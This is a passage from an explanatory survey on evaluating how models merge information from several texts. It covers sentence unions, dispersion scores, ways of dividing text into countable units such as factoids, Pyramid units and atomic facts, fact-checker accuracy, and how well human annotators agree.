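The 27% is not evidence of bad merging, because the model had no way of knowing which facts to include. The 46% does reflect errors, because the model left out more than half of the marked facts when it should have included them all. In the last column, about a third of the facts in the output were true to the article but not among those requested. A checker who had the article but not the marks would have accepted all of these. One third of the facts that the sources did not support came from joining separate passages wrongly, as in Barzilay and McKeown's sentence about dementia.

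These scores come from small models and ten articles, so they are mainly of historical interest. The design has lasted, including the decision to leave the marked passages in their context. People rated fluency at 3.1 out of 5 for a model that received only the passages and 4.6 for the model that received the whole article. In 74% of the examples, a writer needed the surrounding text to connect the passages.

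A single article repeats itself much less than several texts about the same thing do, so *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* uses sets of eight reviews of a hotel or other business, with 1,000 marked examples. It also relaxes the rules to let the output generalize. If a reviewer praises the sushi, the output may say that the food is great. If reviewers mention clean beds, clean windows and spotless bathrooms, it may say that the rooms are clean.

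Readers of reviews would welcome this kind of generalization, since they don't want eight separate opinions of the bathrooms. But a union must keep every detail, and "great food" leaves out the sushi. Under the relaxed rule, the model again chooses what to include, because it decides which details to replace with a generalization, and the coverage score no longer counts those details as lost.

The results suggest that high coverage was easy to achieve. A small model trained with the marks scored 86.4 for coverage and 72.8 for faithfulness to the marked passages. The same model trained without marks scored only 53.7 for faithfulness but still got 76.9 for coverage, probably because reviews often repeat the same topics and a general remark covers many of them. GPT-4, with one worked example in its prompt, scored 85.6 for coverage and 81.6 for faithfulness. All these scores are automatic, and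 the coverage measure agreed only moderately with people's ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.50).

*The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* applies the backwards method to news, with 100 sets of articles and 2,256 matches between a passage in a summary and a passage in a source. The matches can be used to test a model separately on each stage of summarizing, such as picking out the passages that the summary's writer used, grouping passages that give the same information, and fusing a group into a sentence.

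GPT-3.5, with one example in its prompt, scored 0.31 out of 1 for picking the passages, while a smaller model trained for the task scored 0.49. At grouping repeated information, GPT-3.5 scored 0.83 and the specialized model 0.33. The two tests use different scales, but the models' ranking reversed between them. GPT-3.5 recognized repetition well but chose different content from the professional writer, and some of that difference may be the ordinary disagreement that Daumé and Marcu found. A single score for the finished summary would have combined the two results.

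### Tests that one document can pass

The same matches also show that the professional writers did little merging. On average, the closest source passage contained 52% of a summary passage's words, and all the matching source passages together contained 54%. The writers evidently took most phrases from one article and added almost nothing from the others.

A model could do well on any test built on such summaries by finding the best article and summarizing only that. *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?* (Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues, 2022) measured how serious this problem is. The study started with nine sets of four articles from Multi-News, the same collection of news articles and professional summaries. One article was enough to cover 70% of the statements in the summary, and two covered 95%.

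They then automated the count. Their program finds the article that covers most of the summary, adds the article that contributes most of what is still missing, and continues until it has used them all. If cov(k) is the share of the summary covered by the first k articles, out of what all n articles cover together, the dispersion score is

(1/10) × [(1 − cov(1)) + (1 − cov(2)) + … + (1 − cov(n))].

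Each bracket is the share still missing after k articles. In percentages, the nine hand-checked sets would score about (30 + 5)/10 = 3.5. A score of zero means a single article contains everything.

Multi-News as a whole scored 1.8, and WCEP-10, a collection with very short summaries, scored 0.1. The highest score was 16.5, for summaries NIST commissioned in 2006 and 2007, each covering 25 articles. Longer summaries generally need more sources, but length alone does not guarantee a high score, since Multi-News summaries run to more than 200 words.

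Wolhandler and colleagues also trained a summarization model on only the best article in each set. On Multi-News, it did as well as when it had all the articles. But they had picked the best article by comparing it with the reference summary, which gave the model some help with selection. The experiment shows that the other articles were unnecessary for a good score, but it doesn't show that a model could pick the best article without the reference summary.

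A high score on Multi-News is therefore poor evidence that a model can merge texts. Sentence unions avoid this problem if each source sentence contains information that the other lacks, because a model then can't pass by copying only one of them.

Dispersion scores can understate how much merging a collection requires. When Wolhandler and colleagues tried their program on summaries of medical studies, it failed to match "QT" with "quadriceps tendon", which a better matching tool could fix. It also missed the conclusions that require the most merging, those that follow only from several studies together, because it looks for each statement in one source at a time.

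### Do strict tests predict useful summaries?

People who ask for a summary usually want some details left out. In the experiment by Krahmer and colleagues, unions written without a question had the worst average rank of the four kinds of answer, although they did not differ significantly from intersections written without a question. A model could be excellent at unions and still write bloated summaries, and one that loses an occasional detail could be more useful. This objection remains open because none of the studies described here tests whether a model's score on unions predicts how useful its summaries are.

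In the same ranking, once the question had determined what was relevant, people preferred the union to the intersection, ranking the union first for 17 of the 20 questions. A model therefore has to be good at both selecting relevant information and including all of it. Testing these skills separately shows which one needs work.

Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* how such a diagnosis can improve summaries. They used 245 sets of ten articles about the same news event and measured what share of prepared questions could be answered from each summary. When Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the summaries in one step, the share was 48%. It rose to 59% when the model first listed the key points of each article, a statistical method picked a varied subset, and the model wrote its summary from that subset.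 The same change raised the share from 55% to 58% for GPT-4o and from 24% to 37% for Llama 3.1.

The same model did the writing in both cases, so some of the missing answers must have been lost before the final rewriting. It is less certain that selection was at fault. When Claude received all its key points, with no selection, it already reached 57%. But on a larger set of machine-written questions, listing the points did not help by itself (41%, against 42% in one step). Selecting among them raised the share to 55%.

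Padmakumar and colleagues also found that one-step summaries covered the articles unevenly. GPT-4o favored articles at the start of its input, and Llama 3.1 favored those at the end. This complicates the distinction between errors and choices, because a fact left out due to its article's position is not a merging error and is hardly a choice about importance.

Research agents have to find their sources before combining them, so facts can also get lost during the search. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) examined 20 randomly chosen agent logs. In 18, the agent made mistakes while combining the evidence, and in six it searched badly or picked unsuitable studies. *DRBench Pro* (2026) calculates how much of the knowledge that seven models retrieved reached their final reports.

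That separates searching from writing, but writing still includes both selecting and merging. The same is true of tests that supply the right documents from the start. In *MSRS* (2025), GPT-4o received exactly the meeting transcripts it needed, but 60% of its summaries still omitted several minor details and 35% omitted several major ones. *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) reports a similar tendency in weaker models that write surveys from supplied papers. Someone has to check the missing details one by one to find out whether they were lost in merging or left out during selection.

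### Classifying a missing fact

Two recent projects offer parts of a method. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, judges separately whether a sentence belongs in the summary and whether its content is there. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces an agent's wrong answers to the stage that failed: the right page never came up in the search, or it came up and the agent did not open it, or the agent read it and still got the answer wrong. Together with the ways of fixing the content described above, they suggest this procedure:

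1. Check that the model had the fact. If it is in none of the texts that the model read, the search failed, and neither selection nor merging is to blame.
2. Check that the fact is really missing. It may be there in other words, or attached to the wrong person or event.
3. Check what the task required. If the task was a union, or if someone had marked the fact, its absence is an omission whatever the cause.
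4. If the task left the choice open, look for loose ends. A word that makes sense only together with the missing fact suggests a merging error.
5. If there are none, mark the fact and run the model again several times, with the sources in different orders. If the fact keeps disappearing, the model probably has trouble merging it. If it comes back reliably, the model can merge it, and selection is the likelier explanation.

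The fifth step gives only indirect evidence. A mark makes the task easier, so a model that made a merging error without the mark may avoid it once the mark is added.

A person wrote the third version of the AT&T sentence, but suppose a model had written it under the same instruction, to keep the important information. It leaves out that AT&T's partner is Digital. The first source sentence names Digital, so the model had this fact, but the output does not mention the company in any form. The instruction left open whether to include it, so the third step does not settle whether the omission was a merging error or a choice.

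The fourth example contains a merging error. In the output, AT&T will "jointly" develop an interface, but no company can do that alone. The second source sentence calls the companies only "the two", so a writer who starts from it has to take both names from the first sentence, and this output includes only one. A deliberate cut would have removed "jointly" as well.

June is missing too, but nothing else in the sentence depends on it. To find out whether this was an error, the researcher would have to mark the date and run the model again. If June then appeared every time, leaving it out was probably a choice, which that instruction allowed. If the task had been to write a union, both missing facts would have counted as omissions at the third step.

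## Dividing a text into pieces of information that can be counted

The entailment tests for a union end in a pass or a fail, so a merge that lacks one street name gets the same result as one that lacks half the story. To measure how much a merge kept, a researcher has to count pieces of information.

Words are the easiest thing to count. In *Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation*, Hirsch and colleagues counted content words, which exclude words such as "the" and "of". If the merged text has w content words and the missing pieces of information have m, coverage is w / (w + m). The score depends partly on wording, since omitting "fire crews" adds two words to m and omitting "firefighters" adds one. Counting pieces of information instead of words avoids this problem, but someone has to decide how large each piece should be.

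### One missing name, four scores

The table divides the following union coarsely, moderately and finely: "The fire has destroyed a large part of the Waitrose supermarket in Wellington's High Street, where fire crews and investigators remain."

| Division | Units |
|---|---|
| Two units | A fire has destroyed a large part of the Waitrose supermarket in Wellington's High Street; fire crews and investigators remain there. |
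| Five units | A fire has destroyed a large part of a supermarket; the supermarket is a Waitrose; it is in Wellington's High Street; fire crews remain there; investigators remain there. |
| Ten units | A fire has destroyed part of a store; the part is large; the store is a supermarket; it is a Waitrose; it is in the High Street; the High Street is Wellington's; fire crews are there; they were there earlier; investigators are there; they were there earlier. |

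Suppose three merges are perfect except for what they omit. The first lacks the name Waitrose, the second lacks the name and the investigators, and the third ends after "High Street". A unit counts as covered only if the merge entails all of it.

| Coverage by | No name | No name or investigators | No crews or investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Five units | 80% | 60% | 60% |
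| Ten units | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Content words | 92% | 85% | 69% |

The missing name lowers coverage by 8 to 50 points, depending on how the text is divided. The division also changes how the merges rank. With two units, the merge without the name and the investigators is the worst of the three, but with ten units it scores higher than the one that stops early. More careful checking would not remove these differences, because every check is already correct. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how the text was divided, and two systems can be compared only on the same list of units.

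Coverage can be measured with the same list of units for every system, because the units come from the sources or from a reference. For faithfulness, the units come from the output, so each system gets its own list. A merge with one false unit out of five scores 80% for faithfulness. Adding five trivial true units would raise its score to 90% without correcting the error.

### Factoids and summary content units

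In *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (2003), van Halteren and Teufel proposed a rule for choosing the size of units without relying on intuition. They collected 50 summaries, each about 100 words long, of a BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. They called their units factoids, a term Daumé and Marcu also used. Under their rule, two pieces of information count as one factoid unless some summary contains one without the other.

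One analysis of summaries divided "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" into five pieces of information, called factoids: an arrest took place, the police made it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male. "Dutch" and "male" counted separately because at least one summary mentioned only one of them. Fortuyn's wish to become prime minister took up a whole sentence but counted as one factoid, while the word "gunman" contained two.

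The rule divides the texts just finely enough to tell them apart. For the two original fire sentences, it gives only three units: what both sentences share, what only the first adds and what only the second adds. If a faulty merge that leaves out the investigators is added to the collection, the investigators become a separate unit.

Annotators can identify factoids consistently. Each of the two researchers found about 96% of the factoids in the version they agreed on, and about 97% of their marks were correct. Teufel and van Halteren, in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, also found the annotation highly reproducible. However, the list of factoids is never complete. Single summaries contained 32 to 55 factoids, but all 50 together contained 256, and the number was still growing as summaries were added. Annotators may also have to split an existing factoid when they add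 a new text, which changes the scores of texts they have already marked.

The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, generally uses larger units and gives them weights. Annotators read several reference summaries of the same articles, mark the passages that express the same information, and write a label, which is a short sentence stating that information, such as "Metallica sued Napster for copyright infringement". The label and its passages form a summary content unit. The unit's weight is the number of reference summaries that contain it.

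The score of a new summary is D / Max. D is the total weight of the units it contains, and Max is the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose four reference summaries yield six units with weights 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1:

- A summary with the units weighted 4, 3 and 1 has a total of 8. The best three units total 10, so it scores 0.80.
- A summary with the units weighted 4, 2, 1 and 1 also has a total of 8. The best four units total 12, so it scores 0.67, although it contains more information.
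- A summary with only the unit weighted 4 scores 4/4, or 1.00.

The last summary gets full marks because this score measures content selection, and the summary's only unit is the one that all four writers chose. A union missing five of the six units should not get full marks. A later version of the score compares the total with the best total for a summary of average length, so a single unit is no longer enough for full marks. Popular content still counts for more in that version, whereas a union has to keep a detail from one source as faithfully as a detail from all of them. A plain count is therefore better for a union, and it gives these summaries 3/6, 4/6 and 1/6.

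Yixin Liu, Alexander Fabbri and colleagues used unweighted atomic content units in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2023). Annotators wrote these units from one reference summary and stopped splitting them when smaller units would be no less ambiguous to judge.

### Atomic facts

Language models now do much of the dividing, usually into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Sewon Min and colleagues popularized this unit in 2023 with FActScore, which scores a text by the share of its atomic facts that a trusted source supports. A typical prompt, from *FactReasoner* (2025), instructs the model to list statements that each contain a single piece of information, replace pronouns with names, keep the original wording where possible and leave false information uncorrected.

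Models follow such instructions well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 statements that a model had extracted from 15 texts. Only one misrepresented its text, and 13 made no sense without their context. The best method in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro and scored 81.8 out of 100 when compared with atomic facts written by people. That score measures shared words, so differences in wording may account for part of the shortfall.

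However, dividing a text accurately does not determine how large each piece should be. "The supermarket is in Wellington's High Street" could count as one piece of information or two, and the instruction to list single pieces does not specify which.

### Questions and answers

A stricter definition is based on grammar. Each question-answer unit links one verb to one participant or circumstance, so "Mary bought a book yesterday" has three: "Who bought something? Mary", "What did someone buy? A book" and "When did someone buy something? Yesterday".

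*QA-Align* (Brook Weiss, Roit and colleagues, 2021) used these units to find information repeated across pairs of sentences. Two units match if their verbs refer to the same event, their answers refer to the same thing, and their questions ask about the same role. A buyer in one sentence can therefore match the buyer in another sentence whose verb is "sell". Two annotators working separately scored 71 out of 100 for agreement, and teams of three scored 84. Most disagreements arose because one person overlooked a match, so a single annotator will tend to underestimate repetition.

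BART, a small language model of the time, also merged sentences more often when Brook Weiss and colleagues marked the matches in its input. With the marks, 30% of its outputs combined words from different sentences, compared with 20% without them.

The matching rule is too loose for scoring a union, though. "The store" and "the Waitrose supermarket in Wellington's High Street" refer to the same building, so they match as answers to "What did the fire damage?" A merge that left out the name and address would still get full marks for coverage, because those details have no verb of their own and therefore no separate question.

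*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to faithfulness and added questions about nouns that describe events, such as "death". In one of its examples, a paraglider had fallen at Slieve Gullion, but the summary placed the fall 30 miles away in the Annalong Valley, where the rescue team had been training. The question "Where did someone fall?" isolates the error.

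Another summary shows how much the division affects the score. It describes an inquest into the death of a man "who died of measles", but according to the source the cause was still unknown. The summary scores 1 out of 5 when divided into atomic facts and 7 out of 12 when divided into questions and answers. The atomic fact "The man died of measles" is unsupported, while the questions separate his death, which is certain, from its cause.

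Such mixtures are common. Cattan and colleagues examined about 3,100 units from summaries, biographies and search answers, and found that 27% of the verbs and event nouns had both supported and unsupported units. Their method produced 6.3 units per sentence, compared with 4.1 for atomic facts.

They also asked people which of two texts was more faithful to its source. For 37 pairs of news summaries, the difference in question-answer scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with people's judgments, compared with 0.11 for a method that marks unsupported words. For 16 pairs of biographies, the correlation was 0.71 for question-answer units and 0.67 for atomic facts, but this difference is too small in a sample of this size to show that the finer question-answer units are better.

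### Turning Pyramid units into fusion data

Pyramid annotations contain groups of sentences with overlapping content, and each group has a label that briefly states what its sentences share. Thadani and McKeown (2013), in *Supervised Sentence Fusion with Single-Stage Inference*, used these annotations as sentence fusion data, with a group's sentences as the input and its label as the reference.

They removed units with only one source sentence, labels without a verb, and groups in which the marked passages covered less than half of their sentences. They also required the words of each label to appear in the sources. This left 1,858 examples with two to four sentences each, while earlier collections had about 300.

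The references are only loosely intersections of their source sentences. For example, the label "Sodium cyanide use by fisherman decimates fish" has four source sentences, but only one specifies sodium cyanide. Another mentions fishermen who use explosives and cyanide to drive fish into nets, but not the collapse of fish stocks. A strict intersection would be little more than "Fishermen use cyanide". Thadani and McKeown acknowledge that source sentences do not always state everything in the label, because some of it depends on inference or on what a pronoun refers to.

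Labels can also omit some of the shared content, because annotators often divided it into several units. The same group of sentences then appeared more than once, each time with only part of the overlap as its reference. In *Extending Multi-Text Sentence Fusion Resources via Pyramid Annotations*, Brook Weiss, Roit and colleagues (2022) found this in 18% of groups and wrote combined references for them. For example, they joined a label about the three phases of clinical trials to one about their average of 200 patients.

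They also dropped most of the filters and added sentences from the original articles, which increased the collection to 7,505 examples. The filters had favored easy cases. In the old collection, 29% of the references were near copies of a source sentence, compared with 11% in the new one. After training on the new data, BART had a word-overlap score of 45.4 on the old test instead of 40.9.

It is less clear whether the model became better at finding intersections. Given the cyanide sentences, the model trained on the old data wrote "In the Philippines some fishermen use cyanide in fishing". After training on the new data, it wrote that cyanide use there decimates fish. Brook Weiss and colleagues prefer the second version because it includes a critical detail. The first is closer to the strict definition of an intersection, but neither meets it because one source does not mention the Philippines.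 The outputs in the collection are meant to include important information that most of the sources share, as the output of Barzilay and McKeown's program did, so a model trained on the collection also learns to select content.

### How the division changes a checker's results

Recent studies have measured how dividing a text affects programs that check facts. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) divided the same 200 model-written answers with three methods, and the number of facts ranged from 5,198 to 10,686 depending on the method.

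Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a checker treats this sentence as one claim, a wrong year reduces its score to zero. If the checker separates the population, the date and the exclusion, the same error leaves two thirds of the credit. They tested both ways of scoring on 157 biographies in which people had already checked the facts. With five models as checkers, scores for separate parts differed from people's scores by 8 to 8.5 percentage points on average, and scores for whole claims by 9 to 10. However, people's scores were also based on counting atomic facts, which gives an advantage to methods that count small parts.

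Keeping the context with each fact can make the context count twice. For example, a model may extract two facts from a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies at Corinthians, both of which mention the club. If the trophies were right but the club were wrong, the score would be 2/4 if the club counts twice and 2/3 if it counts once. Liu and colleagues remove such duplicates, which brought their scores closer to human scores.

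Division has a different effect when the checker must accept or reject a whole claim. The usual rule is to reject a claim if any unit is judged unsupported, so finer division can make a good checker look too strict. If a checker correctly accepts each true unit 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a true claim with five units 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power), but one with ten units only 60% of the time.

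Dividing claims before checking them can lower scores. On a collection of short claims supplied with evidence, Qwen3.5-397B scored 86.2 out of 100 when it checked each claim whole, and between 81.1 and 85.9 with the three methods of division that Liu and colleagues compared. *DecMetrics* (2025) also reports slightly worse results when every atomic fact has to pass, because some minor facts are hard to verify.

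Dividing a text badly can do more damage than dividing it at all. The method in *CREDENCE* (2026) keeps names and reporting verbs, such as "said", in the units. It was more accurate than FActScore's division on all five collections tested, by 1 to 22 percentage points. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) compares atomic facts with a fixed form with six slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. The form broke short claims into units too vague to check, and its largest losses did not occur with atomic facts. A merged text should therefore be divided into as many units as its content needs, and each unit should make sense by itself.

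### When every unit is true and the text is false

Even when the units are good, checking them one by one can miss an error in how the text joins them. Suppose that, according to one report, a supermarket manager sent the staff home at noon because of a power cut. According to another, a fire destroyed the supermarket's bakery at two o'clock. A model merges the reports into "There was a power cut at the supermarket. A fire destroyed its bakery, and the manager sent the staff home."

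The merge contains three atomic facts (the power cut, the fire and the staff going home), and all three are true, so its faithfulness score is 100%. Yet readers will conclude that the staff were in the building when the fire started, although they had left two hours earlier. A coverage check might show that the reason for sending them home is missing, but it would count this as an ordinary omission, not as a false account of events.

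Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test for this kind of error. They took 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, list the events in each. They shuffled the events and had the model write them as a new story, adding one event at a time as if it came next. In one example, a man's violence leads a woman to leave him and go out with someone else. In the false version, she goes out with someone else first, and this seems to provoke the violence.

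Each summary has four false versions. In the easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of the pairs of events are in the wrong order, and in the hardest, 5% to 15% are. In a manual check of 200 false versions, nearly all contained the same events as the original but had a different meaning.

A checker's success is the chance that it scores the true summary higher than a false one, so random guessing would get 50%. The table gives averages over the four levels.

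| Checker | Success |
|---|---|
| Atomic facts, checked by GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% |
| Whole sentences (best of three methods) | 56.6% |
| Whole text, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% |
| Facts plus order of events, checked by GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% |

Checking atomic facts was no better than guessing. The same model did much better when it read the whole text, so dividing the text had removed evidence the model could use. These false stories were built to defeat checkers, so they do not show how often models join facts wrongly by accident. They also do not show how well the stronger models of 2026 would detect such stories.

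The last row is a method that Zheng and colleagues call DoveScore. It separates events from descriptions, checks each one, and then compares the order of the true events in the two texts:

score = a × E × O + (1 − a) × D

Here a is the share of facts that are events, E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the share of descriptions that it supports, and O is the share of event pairs in the right order. In the supermarket merge, all three facts are events and the source supports all of them, so a and E are both 1. One of the three event pairs, the fire and the staff going home, is in the wrong order, so O is 2/3 and the merge scores 67% instead of 100%.

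DoveScore's advantage over reading the whole text was only one point, and on the hardest level it did slightly worse (57.9% against 58.6%). It also checks only the order of events, so it would not detect a reason attached to the wrong decision if the events stayed in order.

Another approach is to count the connections as units. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) instructs the model that divides the text to restore relations of time, cause and comparison that a sentence leaves out. This should help with "The manager sent the staff home because of the fire", which states the false connection. The supermarket merge contains no "because" or "after", so to catch its error the model would have to work out what readers will infer from the order of the sentences and list that as a unit too.

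## How people write and score merged texts

A score for a merge depends on people, whether a researcher counts units or reads the whole text. People have to write the references and judge enough outputs to show that an automatic checker is right, and they make mistakes at both jobs. Two collections of sentence unions, from 2010 and 2023, tried different ways to keep mistakes out of the references.

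### Five writers and a vote

In *Time-Efficient Creation of an Accurate Sentence Fusion Corpus*, McKeown, Rosenthal and colleagues (2010) set out to collect examples of sentences merged by people, for training and testing programs. They took pairs of sentences from Newsblaster's groups of news articles. If two sentences are too similar, one of them already contains the information in both, and if they are too different, a writer can only join them with "and". A program therefore kept pairs that shared a moderate number of two-word sequences. A person then removed the 44.4% of those pairs that were still unsuitable. Finding 300 good pairs took ten hours.

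For each pair, five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, wrote a sentence that "contains ALL of the information in each", and five wrote one "conveying only the information they have in common". This produced 1,500 unions and 1,500 intersections.

A program then chose one of the five answers for each pair. It compared the words in the answers, giving rare words more weight, and found the two answers that overlapped most. Of those two, it kept the one that overlapped more with all the other answers. The assumption is that similar answers from people who work separately are probably right.

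McKeown and colleagues checked half of the pairs against the original sentences. They found that 88% of all the unions were accurate, and 95% of the chosen ones. For intersections, the figures were only 49% and 54%. They also classified the faults in the answers for 30 pairs:

| Fault | In 150 unions | In 150 intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an intersection instead of a union, or the reverse | 6 | 46 |
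| Copied one of the source sentences | 8 | 21 |
| Left out a clause | 7 | 2 |
| Added a clause | 1 | 10 |
| Used a wrong word | 1 | 3 |

People who merge two sentences rarely invent information, but they do leave some out. In the unions, 21 of the 23 faults are omissions, since a union that copies one sentence lacks whatever the other adds.

Many workers seem to have misread the question about intersections, but the vote also caused errors. At least two of the five workers wrote a correct intersection for 82% of the pairs, yet the program picked a correct one for only 54%. One weakness is that if two workers copy the same source sentence, the copy usually wins, because no two answers can overlap more than identical ones. Copying was much more common in intersections than in unions.

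Intersections are also hard for people who understand the task. The paper's example uses two sentences about the politician Sarah Palin turning against a bridge project. One calls the project a national symbol of wasteful spending, and the other a national scandal. The paper's intersection includes "national scandal", but a symbol of waste is not necessarily a scandal, so under the strict definition the phrase belongs only in the union.

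### One trained writer and three steps

Hirsch and colleagues collected only one union for each pair, but they trained the workers who wrote it. A worker first chose one of the two sentences as a base, then highlighted what the other sentence added, and then wrote the union. In the supermarket fire example, a worker who started from the sentence about the fire crews would highlight only the supermarket's name and address in the other.

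Most of the workers in 2010 had started from one sentence without being told to, then added or removed clauses. Highlighting was the more important change because it makes the writer look for missing information before writing, and omission was the main fault in the older unions.

Using one writer makes sense for unions, since a second correct union would differ only in wording. But if that writer forgets something, there is no second union that might reveal the omission.

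The collection has 1,087 pairs for training models, 349 for adjusting them during development and 477 for the final test. Workers skipped another 458 pairs, about one in five of those they saw. Test scores therefore apply only to pairs that a person found reasonable to merge. A model that answers a search query also has to handle contradictory and awkward pairs.

To check the references, Hirsch and colleagues used their content-word formula for coverage, w / (w + m), where w counts the words in the union and m the missing ones. They had similar formulas for the other two criteria:

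- faithfulness = (w − h) / w, where h is the number of content words that the sources do not support
- freedom from redundancy = (w − r) / w, where r is the number of content words that repeat information

Only coverage has m, the number of missing words, in its denominator, because the w words of the union don't include them. The checked unions had 2,372 content words and a coverage of 98.3%. Solving 2,372 / (2,372 + m) = 0.983 gives about 41 missing words.

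The omissions were small in total but concentrated in a few texts. In a sample of 100 references, eight had coverage faults. If all 41 missing words belong to those eight, each lacks about five content words, roughly a clause. The same references can therefore be described as 98.3% complete by words or 92% complete by sentences.

The 92% is lower than the 95% accuracy of the unions chosen in 2010, but this doesn't show that the older method was better, because different people checked different sentences. Also, someone who counts missing words will probably notice omissions that someone comparing whole sentences would miss.

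### Rating the output of models

Judges rated the models' output instead of counting words. They scored each criterion on a four-point scale, with 4 as the best score. Such a scale lets judges distinguish a small omission from a serious one without listing every missing word.

The models included OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's T5 and PRIMERA, which its developers had trained to summarize several documents together. The scores date from 2023 and are no guide to current models, but they show how an average can hide a fault. T5 left out information and scored only 2.8 on coverage, but its scores on the other criteria raised its overall score to 3.5, the same as GPT-3's.

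Suppose a model only copies one source sentence, and judges give it 2 for coverage and 4 each for faithfulness, redundancy and fluency. Another model merges the sentences but makes one small omission and repeats one detail, so it might get 3 each for coverage and redundancy and 4 each for faithfulness and fluency. Both average 3.5. Someone who wants to know whether a model can merge texts needs the coverage score on its own.

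The share of unions with no faults is harder to inflate, and it was 29.7% for the best model. Hirsch and colleagues report this figure with two other shares, but the three do not add up to 100%, so at least one must be wrong. Even if the true share was several points higher, most of the best model's unions had some fault, despite an average score of 3.5 out of 4.

### When the reference is wrong

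The judges compared each output with the reference rather than with the two source sentences. This saves time, because a judge reads one sentence instead of two and does not have to work out what the union should contain, but errors in the reference carry over into the scores.

Suppose the writer of the reference for the supermarket fire left out the investigators. If a model correctly includes them, a judge who sees only the reference will mark it down for faithfulness, because the reference doesn't support that information. A model that also leaves them out gets full marks, so the worse union scores higher even though the judge followed the instructions both times.

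Faulty references mattered little in 2023. There were eight in 100, compared with roughly 70 faulty outputs from the best model, so most low scores reflected real errors in the output. They would matter much more for a model that got 95 of 100 unions right, because the references would contain more faults than the output. A test like this can't measure models that make fewer errors than the people who wrote its references, unless judges check the outputs against the sources.

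### Asking about one source at a time

Thadani and McKeown had already used untrained people to judge merges against their sources. To check their program's intersections, they showed each Mechanical Turk worker one source sentence and the program's output, and asked whether the output had any new or different information. Workers could answer yes, no or, for ambiguous rewording, maybe.

Six workers judged each output, three for each source sentence. Thadani and McKeown averaged the answers for each source on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the output adds nothing to that source. They then combined the two averages, a and b, with the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b). If one average is 1 and the other is 0, their ordinary mean is 0.5 but their harmonic mean is 0, which is the right score because an intersection has to follow from both sources.

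Nobody had to write a reference or understand what an intersection is. Each worker saw only one of the two sentences, which prevented a repeat of the confusion of 2010. A worker who saw both might have approved anything found in either.

Thadani and McKeown also included two controls, which show how reliable the workers were. In the first, the "output" was the other source sentence. This nearly always adds information, so it should have scored close to 0, and it scored 0.188. In the second, the output used only words from the source sentence on the screen. It should have scored close to 1 but scored 0.863. Some of these outputs were barely grammatical, as in "the accuser the program was molested after aired", so a worker could reasonably be unsure what they meant. The better version of the program scored 0.812, which is fairer to compare with 0.863 than with 1.

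This method could not check coverage, because nobody can tell what two sentences share by looking at only one of them. For a union, by contrast, a judge can check coverage one source at a time, by asking whether that source has any information that the union lacks. To check faithfulness, the judge needs both sources, since a detail missing from one may come from the other. Three short questions per union, two about coverage and one about faithfulness, would replace the comparison with a reference, but the judge would have to read more.

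### How well people agree

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people agree well on some questions about model-written text and poorly on others. Agreement is highest on whether a passage supports a short answer. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored how faithful 50 answers were to the passages a system had retrieved. Their kappa was 0.93 when the scores were reduced to two categories.

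Agreement is much lower when people have to mark the exact words that are wrong, and two groups can report similar error rates without finding the same errors. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared two groups of annotators who marked errors in the same summaries. In the longer summaries, one group marked 176 errors and the other 154, but mostly in different places. The study measured the overlap with F1, which is 1 if all the marks match and 0 if none do. F1 was 0.20 under a strict matching rule and 0.34 under a lenient one. For shorter summaries, it was 0.11 and 0.28.

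Omissions are also difficult to score because a judge may have to decide whether the missing information matters. The clinicians in *OmitEHR* judged both whether information was missing and whether it mattered. For each of 300 sentences from hospital notes, two of them decided whether a summary stated the content directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. Their weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements, was 0.65.

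Two clinicians also reviewed possible omissions in 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two systems had each proposed ten omissions per summary. To decide which sentences were important, one system used what it had learned from older summaries about what clinicians include, while the other asked a language model. The clinicians agreed with each other on 72.0% of the first system's proposals and 73.6% of the second's, but the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.43 and 0.18.

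Kappa differs so much because the clinicians rejected most of the second set. The figures are consistent with each clinician rejecting about 80% of it. Two people who each rejected 80% at random would agree 68% of the time, so agreement of 73.6% is only slightly better than chance.

The disagreement also changes how many omissions the systems appear to find. *OmitEHR* counts every proposal that at least one clinician confirmed, and reports an average of 5.64 confirmed omissions per summary for the learned system and 3.32 for the other. The clinicians disagreed on about 2.8 of the learned system's ten proposals and 2.6 of the other's, so the averages fall to about 2.8 and 0.7 if both have to confirm an omission. The learned system still does better, but about half of its confirmed omissions, and most of the other system's, were confirmed by only one clinician.

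Other clinicians agreed more closely. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians label omissions and hallucinations in 46 medical documents and their summaries. The clinicians' agreement on omissions, measured by F1, was 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for notes on doctor-patient conversations. They agreed less on which sentences were hallucinated, because those were rare.

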